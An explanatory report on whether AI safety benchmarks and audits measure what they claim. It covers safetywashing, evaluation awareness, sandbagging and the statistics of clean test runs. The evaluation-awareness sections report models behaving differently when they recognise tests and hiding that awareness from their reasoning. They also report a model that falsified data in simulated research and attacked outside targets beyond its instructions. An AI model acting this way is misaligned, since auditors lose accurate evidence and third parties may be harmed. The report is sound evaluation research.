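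Kearns fitted several versions of a factor analysis to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles from the BIG-Bench Hard benchmark. In the linear version, one factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests shared. In the structured version, the three largest factors explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

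The results support this only in part. A version with the S-shaped curve but without the size term gave almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve seems to account for most of the result. All three large factors in the structured version still correlate with size. Size also explains only part of why scores rise together, since the average correlation between pairs of tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size.

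A stricter check is to predict scores that were not used to fit the model. Kearns held out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimated abilities from the other 18, and used the weaker 80% of scores on the held-out task to predict the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured version, 1.473 for an existing method that also extracts abilities from scores but does not account for measurement error, and 3.561 for predictions from size alone. The structured version predicted better than the existing method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but its advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and one task, on sequences of events, accounted for about 70% of the gap between the two methods' averages.

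These results may not apply to the models that auditors now examine. All of the models were open and came from a public leaderboard that closed in March 2025 because its tests did not cover the reasoning and agentic abilities of newer systems. BIG-Bench Hard contains no open-ended questions or safety tests. The method also requires each model's size, which companies often keep secret.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

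A test presented as a measure of safety may instead measure a model's general capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is named after the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. The researchers first combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score per model. This score captured about 71% of the variation in those results. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

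For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.40 as low. In the table, a positive figure means that more capable models tended to get safer scores.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
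| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

Around half of the safety benchmarks closely followed capability. On a few, such as sycophancy, more capable models did worse.

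The scoring rule alone can determine how closely a test of calibration tracks accuracy. Calibration is the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. If one assistant answers 90% of questions correctly and always reports 90% confidence, and another answers 60% correctly and always reports 60%, both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Lower is better, so the score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Across chat models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

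A test of truthfulness can be valid even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. Some correlation is expected, because an assistant has to know a fact before it can state it correctly. A customer who receives the right refund period has no reason to care whether the developer improved the assistant's honesty or just built a larger model. The correlation matters more when a developer presents a higher TruthfulQA score as evidence of safety work, since the score would probably have risen without that work. An auditor can account for this by comparing the model with others of similar capability.

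The 2024 study included models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, so the exact correlations may be different today. Kearns's later work supports one of the study's premises. In a much larger set of models, a single component again explained at least 73% of the variation in capability scores. But Kearns studied no safety tests, so this does not confirm the correlations in the table.

### Bias benchmarks

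Benchmarks of stereotyping mostly escaped this criticism, but Ren and colleagues warn that a low correlation with capability does not show that a test is good. An earlier critique, published by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues in 2021, is more damaging to some of these tests. It examined four benchmarks, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, that use pairs of contrasting sentences. Typically, one sentence expresses a stereotype and the other is a slightly altered version that doesn't. If a model consistently assigns a higher probability to the stereotyped sentences, the benchmark counts this as bias.

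Blodgett and colleagues found that the benchmarks often did not clearly define what they measured and relied on unstated assumptions about stereotypes. Comparing a model's scores for two sentences tests for prejudice only if the altered words are the only relevant difference between them. If the second sentence is also clumsier, or names a group that nobody would mention in that context, the model may score the first higher for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

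Later work has mostly repeated this criticism. In 2025, Wallach and colleagues made the same complaint about vague definitions, but Hanna Wallach also co-wrote the 2021 critique, so the two are not fully independent. The figure of 0.29 for CrowS-Pairs shows only that the test measures something other than capability, which could be stereotyping or an accident of how people wrote the pairs.

Developers can also misuse a carefully designed bias test. The BBQ benchmark has two kinds of question. In the ambiguous kind, the text does not contain the answer, and a model shows bias if it answers with a stereotype. Questions of the other kind mostly test reading, because the text contains the answer, and scores on them had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. The designers included these questions only for comparison, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind and other developers have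 presented the scores as a safety result.

### Automatic coding scores and human judgement

Correlations between tests cannot show whether a score predicts anything outside testing. Software offers a fairly direct check, because maintainers of open-source projects decide which code changes to accept. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified instead runs automated tests on the new code. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to judge 296 AI-written changes. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

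People are inconsistent judges, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR therefore counted a 68% approval rate as a score of 100%, so a 34% approval rate became 50%. Even after this adjustment, the automatic scores were on average about 24 percentage points higher than the maintainers'. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. Some of the rejected changes had only stylistic faults, but others broke code elsewhere in the program or failed to fix the original problem.

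The models may still be able to write acceptable code. They had a single attempt, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a maintainer comments on it. METR thinks that better instructions might remove many of the faults. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and current models may do better. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models, but a score of 60% does not mean that a model can resolve 60% of real software problems.

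Automatic tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. Programmers write them to check one particular change, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well, as OpenAI has found in its reviews of coding benchmarks. In a small sample, METR found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of 27 problems.

### Biology scores and work in a laboratory

Governments and AI companies worry that a language model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. One common measure is the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve practical problems in virus experiments. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model outscored 94% of expert virologists in early results.

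Scores depend on the test. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that all the models it compared beat the average human score of 40% on a set of virology questions. OpenAI also rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions about faulty laboratory procedures so that models had to answer in their own words, and on these all the models scored below the median expert's 42%.

Two experiments tested whether models help beginners. Zhang and colleagues gave people with little biology experience a series of difficult problems, some with access to several models and some with only the internet. Average accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and over 17% with the models. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, so it slightly exaggerates the difference. On the virology test, beginners with models scored higher than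 the experts' 22%. The study had 57 participants, and a few of them found questions from two of the other benchmarks posted online, a problem similar to contamination in model testing.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to teach themselves five tasks that together represent the main steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no instructions, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model. The main outcome was success in all three core tasks.

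| Study | Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Virology test on a computer | 27.7% | 5.1% |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Both experiments used models from mid-2025, some of them the same, so the models' age probably doesn't explain the contrast. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks don't measure manual skills, and that beginners may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next. For one task, the models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

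The trial could have missed a real benefit from the models, because only nine people completed the core tasks, far fewer than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial like theirs would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. Participants with models got further on average. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a substantial benefit). The models available in December 2026 are considerably stronger than those tested, and the researchers caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

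It is also unclear how much the trial shows about the virology test's predictive validity. To measure that, researchers would have to give different groups models with different scores and see whether the groups with higher-scoring models did better. Hong and colleagues instead gave one group access to the whole range of models. Their result is still evidence against the cruder inference that a model which outperforms experts on the test will make a beginner competent at laboratory work. Some developers now avoid that inference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a recent language model, describes the virology test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

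### What a valid test would have to show

To be convincing in an audit, a benchmark would need a clear definition and realistic tasks. Its developer would also have to show that models had not seen the questions, and report a margin of error. The scores should explain something that general capability does not, unless the auditor only wants to know whether the answers are right. Someone would also have to compare several models' scores with results outside the test, as METR did for code.

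GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, does comparatively well. Its creators define the subject narrowly, as problems that need only basic arithmetic. They wrote the questions from scratch, using varied prompts as starting points, and had people check them. They gave their own model a calculator so that calculation errors would not hide good reasoning. They also ran their comparisons several times and reported how much the results varied.

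*Measuring what Matters* judges GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics, but notes that the benchmark's creators did not analyse the models' errors or separate reading comprehension from reasoning. Contamination has also probably raised scores over time, since models do noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind. An auditor could use new questions of this kind to support a claim about school arithmetic, but would need other evidence for a claim about logical reasoning in general.

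## When a model can tell that it is being tested

Even a carefully built benchmark depends on the model handling a test question as it would any other request. In 2025, testers checked whether Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would go along with a user's political opinions. The model appeared to recognize the test and replied, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." Fortune (2025) reported that the testers themselves called the test "somewhat clumsy".

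Some machines behave differently when they are being tested. Software in Volkswagen diesel cars recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only while the tests lasted. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model can learn to distinguish tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

Suppose the shop's assistant recognises 80% of the auditor's conversations as tests. It makes a false statement in 4% of the conversations it recognises and in 14% of the others. The auditor will then find:

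measured error rate = 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 14% = 6%

The certificate will list the assistant as 94% truthful, but 14% of real customers' conversations will contain a false statement, assuming the assistant never mistakes a customer for a tester. Testing a larger sample would make the measured 6% error rate more precise but would not bring it closer to 14%. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, making a low score falsely reassuring.

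### Detecting a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". The term does not imply that the model is conscious. This ability alone does not invalidate a test. If a model made false statements in 6% of conversations whether or not it recognised them as tests, a certificate reporting that rate would still be right. An auditor needs to know whether the model can recognise a test, whether its output mentions being tested, and whether its behaviour changes as a result.

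The answers can diverge. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, placed three Claude models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It counted how often each model mentioned evaluation without prompting. It also asked the models directly to tell its simulations from real conversations. Anthropic published the results in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. (A system card is the technical report that a developer issues with a new model.)

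| Model | Mentions evaluation unprompted | Picks the test out of a pair | Recognises a single test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 62% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 72% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 80% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6, the newest of the three models, mentioned tests least often but was the best at recognising them. An auditor who only counted mentions would have concluded that test awareness was declining.

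### How EvalDetectBench measures detection

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures only the first of these abilities, whether a model can tell that it is being tested. It starts with 746 transcripts, which are records of a model's exchanges with a user or another program. Of these, 413 come from tests, including some that developers use in recent system cards, and 333 come from real use, such as chats and coding sessions that users have made public. The model under study produces the test transcripts by taking the tests.

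The model then reads each transcript, followed by a probe question with two possible answers. One probe asks whether the conversation's main purpose was to get something useful for a real task or to evaluate the model's behaviour. Of the 20 probes, 17 ask fairly directly about testing, and 3 ask about indirect signs, such as whether the conversation seems spontaneous or planned.

Some probes work well on one model and hardly at all on another. Li and colleagues therefore use a fifth of the transcripts to find the combination of up to five probes that works best for each model. Each answer of "test" counts as 1 and each answer of "real use" as 0, and the average is the transcript's score:

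P(eval) = number of "test" answers / number of probes

P(eval) is the share of probes that produce the answer "test", so it is 0.8 if four of five do. Despite the name, this does not mean that the transcript has an 80% chance of being a test.

The final figure for each model is its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript has a higher P(eval) than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model that called everything a test would also get 0.5, because every pair would be a tie. Li and colleagues chose this measure because a question about testing may raise a model's P(eval) for every transcript, and if all the scores rise equally, their order and the AUROC stay the same.

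Across 12 models, the AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones. Stronger models released since then may do better. Li and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on how well a model recognises tests in ordinary testing, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the models answer the probes honestly, which nobody has tested.

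### Problems with measuring awareness

A measure of awareness needs evidence of validity as much as a measure of truthfulness does. Li and colleagues had six models judge real-use transcripts written by all six. None of these transcripts came from a test, so which model wrote a transcript should not have affected its score, but it accounted for 11.25% of the variance in P(eval). Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least test-like. Those transcripts scored 0.41 on average, compared with 0.53 for transcripts by GPT models and 0.60 for those by Gemini models.

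Messick called this construct-irrelevant variance, and it can change which model ranks as the most aware. Li and colleagues recommend taking real-use transcripts from the same model family as the model under study. Where there are too few, they apply a statistical correction that recovers part of the difference.

The concept of a test is also ambiguous. On two benchmarks of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 answered "test" at most 5% of the time when asked about the motive for the exchange. On the same transcripts, it answered "test" more than 89% of the time when asked where the exchange came from. Both answers are defensible, because a benchmark can consist of genuine work.

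A model that appears to recognise tests may only be recognising their formatting. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 models whose weights anyone can download. On one set of chat transcripts, 24 of them beat chance at recognising tests, and the best had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. The researchers then used prompts in which tests and real requests each appeared in both a benchmark style and a casual style. The AUROC of one version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from 0.676 to 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, apparently because it had learned to recognise the benchmark style.

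A model that recognises tests only by their layout may still behave differently whenever a test looks like a benchmark, so an auditor can't treat it as unaware. Changing the layout would probably solve this problem, but it would not work on a model that recognises the purpose of a test from its content.

### Awareness that does not appear in the text

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Auditors can search it for remarks about testing, but it may leave out a distinction that the model makes internally. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared the chains of thought of six open models with their activations, the numbers that a model computes at each layer as it processes text. In every model, a simple measure of the activations at the best layer separated benchmark prompts from real chats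 with an AUROC above 0.7.

At least 93.9% of each model's responses to an honesty benchmark contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The strength of the internal signal of test awareness on a prompt was only weakly correlated with whether the response mentioned testing (below 0.19). These figures may understate how often the models mentioned testing, because Heidari and colleagues told the grading model to choose the lower score when in doubt. The internal signal may also partly reflect formatting, since benchmark prompts and real chats differ in style as well as purpose.

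Developers report similar gaps in their own models. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words. OpenAI studies a broader pattern it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight outside the scenario it has been given. It warns that this reasoning may not remain visible in the chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests treating a test that prompts such reasoning much like a contaminated one.

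### Does behaviour change?

Researchers measure the effect on behaviour by keeping a request the same and changing the cues around it. Nayan and colleagues gave one small model 2,587 pairs of matching prompts, with one version presented as real and the other as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% in the real version to 10.7% in the hypothetical one. Clear compliance hardly changed, and most of the drop in refusals was matched by a rise in ambiguous answers.

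They also put 200 harmful requests to 35 models with different introductions. Of 140 comparisons with the original wording, 21 showed a statistically significant change, and in one model a hypothetical framing raised compliance by 30 percentage points. On average, telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance by 4.8 points, while telling them that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8. Both cues made the models more careful by about the same amount, which does not fit the idea that models behave well only when they detect a test. When the researchers searched the answers for keywords instead of having a language model judge them, they found only one significant change.

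A model's behavior may also depend on the kind of test it identifies. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) gave the open model Qwen3-32B 55 harmful requests, 500 times each, and sorted the remarks about testing in its chain of thought. The model complied 57% of the time when its chain of thought mentioned a test of abilities, such as following instructions, and 25% of the time when it mentioned a test of safety. The gap ranged from 24 to 46 percentage points when the researchers also strengthened or weakened the model's internal signal of test awareness. An audit that reports only how often a model mentions being tested would miss this difference.

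Zhuang and Aranguri then inserted such remarks into reasoning that had contained none, to test whether the remarks caused the difference. In their results, remarks about safety raised compliance and most remarks about abilities lowered it, the reverse of the earlier pattern, but in their discussion they describe the opposite effect. The correlation is therefore clear for this model and these requests, but its cause is unclear. The researchers chose these requests because they drew the most remarks about testing.

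A Transluce experiment in August 2026 varied the apparent identity of the user. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues assembled 280 identities in four equal groups: well-known people in AI, unknown people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. They put each person's details where a coding assistant would normally find them. Claude models predicted their own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated their chances of answering hard questions correctly, graded answers and responded to borderline requests.

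On average, Claude responded only slightly differently to well-known AI people than to ordinary users. With the well-known people, its confidence that it would act as it had predicted was 1.4 percentage points lower, its estimated chance of solving a hard question was 1.5 points lower, and its grades were 0.11 lower on a ten-point scale. It wrote out reasoning about its own predicted behaviour 4 points more often. It refused borderline requests about as often with both groups.

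A few people had larger effects. The name of Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, lowered Claude's stated confidence by 5 points, and Claude treated her borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. Her name also lowered the confidence stated by 22 of 24 models from several companies, significantly for 16 of them. But Zhong and colleagues chose her for that comparison because she had one of the largest effects on Claude. When they tested all 280 identities on GLM-5.2, a model from a different family, her effect ranked 45th.

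Average changes of this size would not overturn most audit findings, but they suggest that the shop's auditor should use ordinary customer accounts instead of one in the auditor's own name. Safety tests that use invented people and companies cannot detect a model's reaction to a real person. The chain of thought also gives little warning of these reactions in the newest Claude and GPT models, which mentioned the user's identity there in under 3% of cases, compared with 30% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 63% for one recent Gemini model.

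### The evaluator that declined to give an assessment

In January 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception and sabotage, followed by a second version two days later. In preliminary tests, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo decided that it could learn little more about the model's alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its developer intends) without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take a long time, and declined to give a formal assessment.

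Anthropic's system card includes an account of this, co-written by Apollo, which states that the testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Heidari and colleagues later attributed the decision to the model's awareness that it was being tested, but the system card shows that lack of time also played a part. Financial auditors can similarly issue a disclaimer of opinion when they cannot get enough evidence to judge a company's accounts. A disclaimer is different from an unfavourable opinion, and Apollo's decision is likewise not a sign that the model was unsafe.

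UK AISI, which had three working days with the same model, chose instead to report that it had found no sabotage of safety research, but added that evaluation awareness made it harder to tell whether this result was valid. It also found that the model mentioned testing in only 2.3% of interactions, whereas Apollo saw high levels, so the rate seems to depend on the test as well as the model.

In September, Apollo did publish figures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra mentioned evaluation in 41.1% of samples at one high setting for reasoning effort and in 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, given this much awareness and only three days of testing. Publishing the figures with this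 caveat gives outsiders more information than declining to publish them, but a reader who saw only the fall in falsification would be misled.

### Remedies and their limits

**More realistic tests.** Auditors can remove cues that show a model it is being tested. This is fairly easy when the model is a shop assistant, since auditors can imitate customers' messages, but much harder when it uses websites, files and other programs. UK AISI simulated a difficult cybersecurity exercise in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not specify whether using the internet was allowed, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. Its chain of thought often mentioned that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation.

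If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified the targets as fake, the test makes it look more dangerous than it is. But UK AISI notes that other companies' models have wrongly described real environments as simulated before exceeding their instructions. Awareness of being tested can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is, and a model that mistakes a real environment for a test could cause harm.

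**Replayed conversations.** A tester can also take a real exchange, keep the earlier part and have a new model write the next turn. OpenAI did this with 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, using another model to simulate the software tools' responses. A judge model was then shown each original alongside its replay and asked to pick the original. It chose the replay 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

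The replays still differed somewhat from real use. Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, though that traffic came from several models. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model mentioned evaluation. Awareness is therefore less likely to explain the improvement, but OpenAI could exclude only cases where it appeared in the text.

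A model may also notice that it did not write the earlier part of a replayed conversation. UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, detected between 9% and 35% of inserted passages that went against its preferences, with no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual answer without reporting that they had not written the passage. Li and colleagues found that the original writer's style still affected P(eval) even after they replaced up to nine of the last messages in a conversation.

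Anthropic recorded how Claude Opus 4.6's activations differed between a prompt that described a test and one that described an ordinary conversation, then weakened that difference while the model worked. In one version of this experiment, misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful instructions, but it remained below Claude Sonnet 4.5's normal level. Misbehaviour stayed near zero in three staged scenarios, including one about blackmail.

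Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to assist with misuse in real life than in tests, or thinking about whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, and it did not completely remove the model's awareness of being tested. Internal signs of that awareness remained fairly common in the blackmail scenario, even when the text hardly mentioned testing. Auditors without access to a model's internals cannot use this method.

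**Sampling live use.** Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's article that nobody should trust test environments alone. He wants auditors to find a way to sample a model's behavior without the model detecting that it is being observed. Real conversations have the advantage of involving real users and no simulation for the model to detect.

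Jacob Steinhardt, the computer scientist who leads Transluce, replies that randomly sampling interactions does not help anyone anticipate new problems. His objection is strongest for rare, severe harms. A random sample could easily miss the one user trying to build a weapon, and there is no public use to sample before a model's release. For the shop's assistant, most errors are frequent and minor enough to find after launch. Its auditor could test the assistant before launch and then check a random sample of customers' conversations in the first month. If the error rate were 6% in the test and 14% in the sample, the auditor would know that the test result did not carry over, but would need to do more work to find out whether this was because the assistant could tell it was being tested.

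## From a limited set of tests to claims about everyday use

Suppose the shop's auditor runs 3,000 test conversations that the assistant cannot tell from real ones, and the assistant never invents a right to a refund. Its failure rate could still be above zero. An assistant that invents such a right in an average of one in every 10,000 conversations has about a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests.

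### What a clean result rules out

If every test has the same probability p of failing, and no result affects another, the probability of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, an auditor who sees no failures can divide three by the number of tests to get an approximate 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the auditor would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The auditor cannot use these tests to distinguish well between 0.1% and lower rates.

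Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on how many people use the product. In a shop with 2,000 conversations a day, that rate would mean up to two invented refunds a day. If the model behind the assistant handles 100 million requests a day for all its customers, a 0.1% failure rate means 100,000 failures a day. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes this multiplication as a first-order approximation, because it assumes independent requests and fixed conditions. The true number could be far lower, since 0.1% is the upper limit estimated from the tests.

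In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated how often a model with a given failure rate would produce a clean result. In the table, 520 is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of eight test sets Kaur examined.

| True failure rate | Clean result in 520 tests | In 2,100 tests | In 10,000 tests | In 100,000 tests |
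|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Existing test sets are therefore large enough for harms that occur about once in 100 requests, but much too small for harms that occur once in 10,000. The number of tests an auditor needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially believes the model is equally likely to have a certain harm rate or half that rate. The regulator would need 915 tests with no harmful results if the higher rate is 1%, but 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

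A company can easily publish the upper bound, yet few benchmarks come with any estimate of uncertainty. Kaur looked at nine public reports by leading developers and found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests.

### Tests that fail together

The auditor probably did not write 3,000 separate prompts. Suppose a program made 30 variants of each of 100 templates, and the assistant fails either every variant of a template or none. The auditor then has only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 3%.

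Variants usually fail together only some of the time. Statisticians allow for this with a correction called the design effect:

effective number of tests = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If ρ is 0.1, the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to about 770 independent ones, which puts the bound at roughly 0.4%. This is an approximation, and it requires a value for ρ. The auditor can't estimate ρ from a run with no failures, because such a run doesn't show whether failures come in clusters. The auditor could use results from an earlier version of the assistant that sometimes failed, or assume a pessimistic value.

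Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an older model. Anthropic sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and found four prompts with at least one answer more harmful than a standard refusal. That puts the share of such prompts between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users' exposure to harm depends on how many answers are harmful, and the report does not give that number for the 1,640 answers sampled. For one of the four prompts, about half the answers were harmful.

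Red-teamers who adapt each message to the model's last reply may also overestimate how many tests they have run. Kaur counts a hundred such messages from one expert as a single test, and a second test would require starting again with a different person or a new random seed.

### Tests that differ from real use

The upper bound applies only to the kind of conversation that the auditor tested. Suppose all 3,000 conversations were about refunds, and refunds make up 60% of what customers ask about. In the worst case, the assistant fails in every other conversation, so the bound on its overall failure rate is:

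0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 100% ≈ 40%

The auditor's existing knowledge of such products, not the 3,000 tests, is the reason nobody would expect an assistant to be perfect on refunds and hopeless on warranties.

Kaur compared the wording of two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. On one measure of similarity, the test prompts scored 0.18 with each other and only 0.057 with the real messages. This is unsurprising because most people do not ask chatbots for anything harmful. The test prompts might still resemble those of real attackers, but Kaur knows of no large public collection that could be used to check. The shop's auditor, by contrast, can draw a random sample from last month's customer messages, although customers may ask different things once they know that a machine is answering.

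### When the grader makes mistakes

Reading 3,000 conversations takes people a long time, so auditors often have another language model grade them. Such a grader misses some failures and flags some good answers. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. If the auditor knows both, an old formula from medical statistics recovers the true failure rate:

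true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When failures are rare, even a small error rate on good answers can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a grader flags 3% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.98. The true failure rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.3%. In 10,000 answers there would be about 128 failures, and the grader would catch about 103 of them. It would also flag about 197 of the 9,872 good answers, so about two-thirds of its 300 flags would be false alarms.

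The result is very sensitive to specificity. At 0.99, the same 3% would imply a true failure rate of 2.5%, and at 0.97 it would imply no failures. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) have people label a separate calibration set, estimate sensitivity and specificity from it, and carry the uncertainty through to the final estimate. If the auditor had 10,000 graded answers and a calibration set of 500 good answers and 100 bad ones, their method would give a 95% interval from 0 to about 2.8%. Nearly all of that width comes from having only 500 good answers in the calibration set. Paying people to label more good answers would narrow the interval, but automatically grading another million answers would barely change it.

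The correction also becomes unstable if the grader is weak, in line with *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). With a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.8, the correction divides by 0.1, which multiplies any error in the observed rate by ten.

A weak grader does the most damage when it flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a grader for AI agents that carry out transactions, much like the shop's assistant. The grader caught only about one in five defect patterns. The auditor could multiply the upper bound by five if the grader missed failures at random, but a grader that never detects a certain kind of fault will pass it however many conversations it grades. The paper concludes that a flag rate of 0% puts no limit on the true failure rate without independent evidence, such as human labels.

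### Why a test of ability gives a minimum

An auditor who worries about cyberattacks or biological weapons wants to know whether a model can do something at all. Success without cheating shows that the model has the ability, but failure may only mean that the auditor wrote a poor prompt, left out a useful tool or stopped the test too early. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and how close it is to the model's actual ability depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out the model's best performance.

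METR measures a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of task at which it has a 50% chance of success. Staff estimate how long a human expert takes to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fit a curve that relates this time to the model's chance of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the staff first try the model on a small set of tasks, choose the software that gives it tools and manages its steps, and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger set. Afterwards they check whether it had a large enough budget of text to work with, and whether it got any points by exploiting the scoring. Without the last check, the score could be too high to serve as a lower bound on ability.

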